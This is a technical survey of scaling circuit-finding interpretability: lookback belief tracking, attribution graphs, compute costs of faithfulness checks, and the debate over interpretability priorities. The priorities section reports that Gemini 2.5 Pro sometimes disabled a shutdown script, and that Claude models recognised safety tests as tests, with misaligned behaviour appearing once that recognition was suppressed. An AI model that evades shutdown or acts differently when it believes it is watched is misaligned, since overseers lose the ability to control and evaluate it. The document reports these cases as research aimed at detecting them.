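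### Belief tracking in models with up to 405 billion parameters

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-405B. They gave the models short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believes a container holds.

The researchers first guessed the algorithm, then looked for each of its variables inside the model. Most tests patch the whole residual stream at a chosen token, one layer at a time, on 80 stories for which the model answers correctly. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, so one such experiment takes 6,400 patched runs, or about six minutes of arithmetic on an H100 with 200-token prompts. The same experiment on Llama-3.1-405B, which has 126 layers, would take less than an hour.

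These experiments need so little compute because they do not search for heads or edges. They show which token and layers hold a piece of information, but not which components put it there. The researchers only compared some heads' weights with the directions that carry the information, which is weaker evidence than patching the heads.

#### How a lookback works

In a lookback, the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy is an address, stored next to content the model may need later, and the other is a pointer, stored at the token where the model needs that content. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the content.

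In these stories, the copied information is mostly about order. The model marks each character, container and drink as first or second. At the token for each drink, it stores the marks of the character and container that go with that drink. When the question names a character and a container, one lookback finds whether the right drink is first or second, and another then retrieves the word for it.

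One test separates these two steps well. Suppose that the answer to the original story is "coffee", the second drink, and the first drink is "beer". In another story, the answer is "tea", and tea is the first drink there. The researchers patched the last token from the second story into the first:

- In layers 34 to 52 of Llama-3-70B, this changed the answer to "beer".
- After layer 56, it changed the answer to "tea".

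"Beer" isn't the right answer in either story. The model could produce it only if the patched activations encoded "the first drink" and the model then retrieved that drink from the original story. The retrieval therefore probably happens between layers 52 and 56.

When the story says that one character can see the other, the model uses another lookback, between layers 24 and 31, to add information about what the watched character did. Prakash and colleagues are not certain what this lookback retrieves, but their experiments suggest that it is the watched character's order mark.

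#### What the larger model required

Llama-3-70B ran on two 80 GB A100 GPUs. Llama-3.1-405B needs about 405 GB for its weights even at 8 bits per parameter, so the researchers used the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that runs experiments on large models remotely.

For Llama-3-70B, they also trained masks to find the few directions in the residual stream that carry each piece of information. They skipped this step for the other two models because of limited compute. Tests on whole residual streams gave the same pattern in all three models, so the broad mechanism seems to hold across a 29-fold range of model sizes.

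The evidence comes from stories with a fixed structure. On BigToM, a set of more natural stories, Llama-3-70B encoded similar information in similar layers but along different directions, so a detector built from one set of stories would probably not work on the other.

### Architecture, size and the spread of circuits

A circuit with a few heads needs fewer follow-up tests than one with a hundred. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the number of heads in a circuit depends more on the design of the model's attention than on the model's size. The study compares three Pythia models, in which every head has its own key and value, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention.

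The measure is the number of heads a researcher has to disable, starting with the most important, to cut the model's performance on a task by 80%. The last column covers only facts that all three models in a family can recall.

| Model | Indirect objects | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
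| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The differences between the families are much larger than the differences between sizes within a family. Neither family shows a steady increase with size across all the tasks, which is some evidence that larger models don't always have more diffuse circuits.

However, the data do not separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that a fair test would need matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. The prompts for facts also differed, with sentences to complete for Pythia and questions for Qwen2.5.

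The unit of measurement also differs between the models. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven heads share each key and value, so disabling one value affects seven heads, compared with one in Pythia. Some of the apparent concentration could come from this difference alone.

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head is in the first layer for both indirect objects and facts, so disabling it might damage the model's processing of text in general. Venkatesh disabled heads in other layers as a control, which did little harm, but that doesn't show whether the first-layer head is specific to these tasks. Measuring the model's loss on unrelated text with that head disabled would help settle this.

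The measure also varies a lot with the choice of questions. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 heads disabled for the shared facts but only four for the full set of facts it knew. The result of 135 for Pythia-160M means disabling nearly all of its 144 heads. For facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's table gives one head but its text gives eight. The study raises a good question about architecture, but its evidence is too weak to answer it.

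### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent open models are mixtures of experts. A router chooses which MLPs (the experts) process each token, so the circuit graph depends on the token. Patching an early activation can also change which experts a later layer uses. An ordinary gradient doesn't capture this change because the router's choice is discrete.

Treating each expert as a separate node also adds many edges. A model with 48 layers and 32 heads per layer has about 3.6 million edges if each layer's experts count as one MLP. If the 128 experts in each layer count as separate nodes, it has about 41 million, slightly more than Llama-3-70B. If the router selects eight experts per layer, only about 4.7 million of these edges are active on any one token.

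Some studies of these models examine whole experts instead of tracing edges. *What Gets Activated* (2026) looks for experts that specialise in a subject area ("domain experts") and for "driver experts", and examines which tokens activate them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also interprets models at the level of the expert. Studying experts reduces the number of units from millions of edges to a few thousand, but each expert is a network with many neurons. Tigges and colleagues instead studied single neurons.

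### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so its place in a comparison by parameter count is unclear. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes what Anthropic's researchers found in the model using attribution graphs. They checked the graphs by changing some of the features in the original model.

When continuing a rhyming poem, the model chose a likely rhyme in advance and built the next line towards it. The poem's first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

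In the graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which supported the answer "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both a two-step route and a memorised association.

### Units searched and reported compute

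Few of these studies report enough to work out their total compute. The table includes CodeLlama-13B for comparison.

| Model and task | Unit searched | Method | Reported compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B, multiple choice | Heads and MLPs that write to the output | Direct effects, then patching | Not reported | 45 components, with a partial explanation of the letter heads |
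| Gemma-2 9B, off-by-one addition | Heads | Path patching | About 2 hours per target on one A6000 | Three groups of heads, 78.4% faithfulness |
| CodeLlama-13B, true/false expressions | All edges | Learned masks | 1,120 H100-hours per circuit | Circuits of 1,041 and 1,464 edges |
| Llama-3-70B, answers from a passage | Heads, attention layers and MLPs at the last token | Patching of direct effects | Not reported | 13 heads, a few of which point to the source |
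| Llama 70B, choosing from a list | Queries of all heads at the last token | Learned mask | A100 and A6000 GPUs, hours not reported | 79 heads, 86% successful transfers |
| Llama-3-70B, beliefs | Residual stream at chosen tokens, layer by layer | Patching and learned masks over directions | Two A100s, hours not reported | Lookbacks located to ranges of layers |
| Llama-3.1-405B, beliefs | Residual stream at chosen tokens, layer by layer | Patching | Remote service, hours not reported | Same pattern as in Llama-3-70B |
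| Pythia and Qwen2.5, up to 7B, three tasks | Heads | Disabling heads in order of importance | Not reported | 2 to 135 heads in Pythia, 1 to 6 in Qwen2.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (size unpublished), poems and capitals | Transcoder features on one prompt | Attribution graphs and changes to features | Not reported | Planned rhymes and two-step recall |

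## Reading and checking a large circuit

When researchers say that a circuit-finding method scales, they can mean that it runs on a large model, that the circuits it finds there are faithful, or that people can understand those circuits. The running times in earlier sections are evidence only for the first of these claims.

A method can run without finding a faithful circuit. Plain EAP-IG scored every edge of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but even its circuits with 300,000 edges did not reach a faithfulness of 0.4. A circuit can also be fairly faithful without anyone understanding it. The circuits that Edge Pruning found in CodeLlama-13B came within three percentage points of the model's accuracy, but no one has worked out what most of their edges do.

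Some circuits are easy to understand but come from methods that do not yet run at scale. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned each model to the part responsible for a task. Many of the remaining neurons correspond to natural concepts, and the connections between them are simple. But the method requires training a new model instead of studying an existing one, and the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

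### What checking costs

A faithfulness curve requires a pass over the data for every circuit size. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues uses ten sizes, but the largest is the whole model, which leaves nine circuits to run. Nine forward passes of Llama-3-70B over 5,000 tokens take about 13 seconds on an H100 at the speed assumed earlier. EAP takes about 11 seconds to score all the edges, so checking the circuits takes slightly longer than finding them.

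Running a circuit also takes extra additions, as an ACDC test does. Even if the code starts from a shared total, the worst case, a circuit with half of the edges, takes about 1.6 × 10¹¹ additions per token in Llama-3-70B. This is slightly more work than the forward pass itself.

Researchers can avoid these additions by keeping or patching each component's output as a whole. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls this source-level evaluation and warns that it makes circuits look better than they are. If a circuit includes one edge from a component, the test keeps every outgoing edge from that component, and a first-layer head in Llama-3-70B has 15,249 of them. In the Pythia experiments, source-level evaluation raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

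A good faithfulness curve doesn't show that every edge in the circuit is necessary, or that the search missed nothing important. Answering those questions exactly brings back the cost of patching. These are the estimates for a 5,000-edge circuit in Llama-3-70B, again with 5,000 tokens and one full forward pass per test:

| Check | Tests | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness at nine sizes | 9 | 0.004 |
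| Remove each edge from the circuit | 5,000 | 2 |
| Remove each pair of edges from the circuit | 12.5 million | 4,900 |
| Test every edge outside the circuit | 39.7 million | 15,400 |

Testing each edge in the circuit is computationally feasible, but testing the edges outside it takes as much compute as the full ACDC search that gradient methods were meant to replace.

#### Controls for chance

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues explain that the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

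Circuit searches also require a very large number of comparisons. If an edge with no real effect had a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing a test, about 40,000 of Llama-3-70B's edges would pass by accident, far more than the circuits in most studies contain. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and measuring its uncertainty.

One way to check a circuit is to repeat the search and keep only the edges that most runs select, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests. This takes little compute with gradient methods, but each Edge Pruning run on CodeLlama-13B took 1,120 H100-hours. Three runs and a control run on a copy of the model with random weights would take 4,480 H100-hours.

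### Pruning and testing attribution graphs

An attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, including influence that passes through other features. They take the absolute weight of each edge and divide it by the total for all the edges into the same node. If $A$ is the table of these shares, the total influence along paths of every length is

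$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

For example, if feature P supplies 60% of the output node's input, and feature Q supplies half of P's input, then Q has an influence of 0.3 through P. The calculation takes very little compute because the graph has no cycles, which lets the code pass the influence back from the output in a single sweep.

On typical prompts, pruning leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by only 20%. That still leaves hundreds of nodes and often tens of thousands of edges. A person spending one minute per edge would need more than eight working weeks to read a graph with 20,000 edges. Researchers instead use an interactive viewer to follow the main paths and group similar features by hand.

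One of these simplified graphs shows how the 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three main paths start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features that promote the word's first letter, and they meet at features for "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the method does not explain.

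#### Whether the graph matches the model

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with their largest CLT for it, the modified model matched the original's next-token prediction 50% of the time. They tested only prompts where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

The attribution graph for a single prompt reproduces the model's output exactly, but only because it includes error nodes and uses fixed attention patterns. This match is not evidence that the features interact in the same way as the model's own parts.

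Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph's predictions by changing features in the original model and measuring the effects. In the 18-layer model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured feature effects was 0.72. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects on the activations had a cosine similarity of 60% to 80%, where 100% means the same direction. The square of the cosine is the share of the actual effect's squared size that lies in the predicted direction, so that share was only 36% to 64%.

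These results support using the graphs to find hypotheses, but a single edge needs its own test before anyone relies on it. Errors can also build up over many more layers in an 80-layer model.

### Circuits that are important but not specific

In a May 2026 study, Li and Subramani ask two further questions about a circuit: whether it is consistent, meaning that the same parts matter from one example to the next, and whether it is specific, meaning that it would look less important for an unrelated task.

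Li and Subramani used six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and school science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of heads and MLPs by gradient score, and separately the top 10% of MLP neurons. A task's circuit consists of the parts selected for at least half of its examples.

Heads and MLPs were much more consistent than neurons. With EAP-IG, the median share of an individual circuit that belonged to the task's circuit was 88.6% for heads and MLPs and 3.9% for neurons. With RelP, the medians were 78.4% and 4.5%.

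To measure specificity, they set each task's circuit to zero and tested accuracy on 200 new examples of every task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$ from removing task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A}\Delta_A^B$$

For heads and MLPs, removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. The gap was only 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani conclude that whole components are too coarse to isolate how a model does one task, while single neurons are too fine to describe the task in general. They found preliminary evidence that feature circuits don't solve the problem either.

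The result for components may depend on the small size of the models. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLPs, so the top 10% is about 23 components. With EAP-IG, MLPs made up more than 90% of a Gemma circuit, and the model has only 26 MLPs. Two circuits that each contain 22 of them must share at least 18, whatever the tasks are. In Llama-3-70B, the top 10% would be 520 components, of which at most 80 could be MLPs. Circuits there could therefore overlap less, but they may not.

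The study does show a weakness in a common control. Li and Subramani also compared most circuits with random sets of the same size and mix of components, and for most tasks the circuit mattered more. Several studies of larger models, including those on off-by-one addition and filter heads, made a similar comparison with random heads. This comparison shows that a circuit is important, but not that it matters more for one task than for others.

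Testing specificity takes little compute once the circuits exist. Running each of six circuits on 200 prompts from each of six tasks takes 7,200 forward passes. For Llama-3-70B and 64-token prompts, that is about two minutes of arithmetic on an H100.

### Is a full account worth the cost?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to explain large models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up this goal in favour of narrower problems in AI safety. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists several reasons:

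- Dictionaries such as SAEs leave a large error that shows no sign of going away. Larger ones find new concepts in what smaller ones treated as error.
- Models compensate for damage, so interventions give unclear results.
- The behaviours that matter most now involve long reasoning and the use of tools, and most existing methods struggle with these.

The team recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one of its examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests because it often recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Finding the best direction took two forward passes, one for each prompt in a single pair, and SAE features did no better. By comparison, training a CLT for an 80-layer model would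 take an estimated 34,000 H100-hours.

Another example needed no access to the model's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

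Both examples concern behaviour that researchers had already noticed, and neither shows how the model computes it. DeepMind's team still considers complete reverse-engineering one of several approaches worth trying, and recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool when trained transcoders are available.

#### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, defended the ambitious goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares a full account of a model to a software debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Outside tests give only a few bits of information at a time. Gao also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if researchers know why it works.

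Gao compares the 2022 circuit for indirect objects with the newer sparse circuits as evidence of progress. The older circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. The sparse circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that this is not a direct comparison, because the sparse models were built to be interpretable. Gao also accepts that the approach can't scale to the largest models, but expects it to reveal patterns that would make other methods more efficient.

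Gao says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, and takes this as a sign that the field still has plenty of progress to measure. The zero scores are also consistent with DeepMind's view that the goal is far out of reach.

A commenter replied that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Even answering one question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The large amount of compute needed to test edges outside a circuit is a small example of this problem.

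Others object to judging interpretability by immediate results. A commenter on DeepMind's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their discoveries. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that interpretability methods have to compete with simpler methods with less overhead, so work survives by improving a score, whether or not it improves understanding.

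#### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic, which developed attribution graphs, has also moved away from the goal of a complete account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now favours work that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. The company also has to investigate real incidents, and understanding them often depends on knowing what the model was representing internally when it acted.

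Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its activations into text is proving tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this translation with two networks that start as copies of the model. One generates a description of an activation, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

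This method doesn't necessarily take fewer resources to set up than a dictionary. Two full copies of a 70-billion-parameter model have 140 billion parameters, close to the 164 billion estimated earlier for the transcoders of an 80-layer model. A person can read the result directly, but according to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may include thoughts the model did not have. Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

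#### Letting AI agents read the circuit

If reading is the bottleneck, AI agents could do much of it. Cammarata, whose team at Goodfire used agents to describe neurons, proposes studying the model's own neurons and experimenting on them at a scale only agents can manage. DeepMind's team also lists investigations by agents among the field's successes.

Using an agent to read a large circuit appears to take little compute. An agent with 70 billion parameters that processed 1,000 tokens for each of 20,000 edges would use about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or 1.6 H100-hours, while a person would need eight weeks. The size of a pruned graph is therefore a much weaker objection than it was when people had to read every edge themselves.

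Reading a circuit faster doesn't make it more faithful, though. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability was also meant to explain and anticipate surprising behaviour in new situations, and that nobody knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on companies' models with unpublished architectures. An agent could also write a convincing explanation of a circuit that appeared by chance. Agents can run the controls too, but each test still needs its own forward passes through the model.
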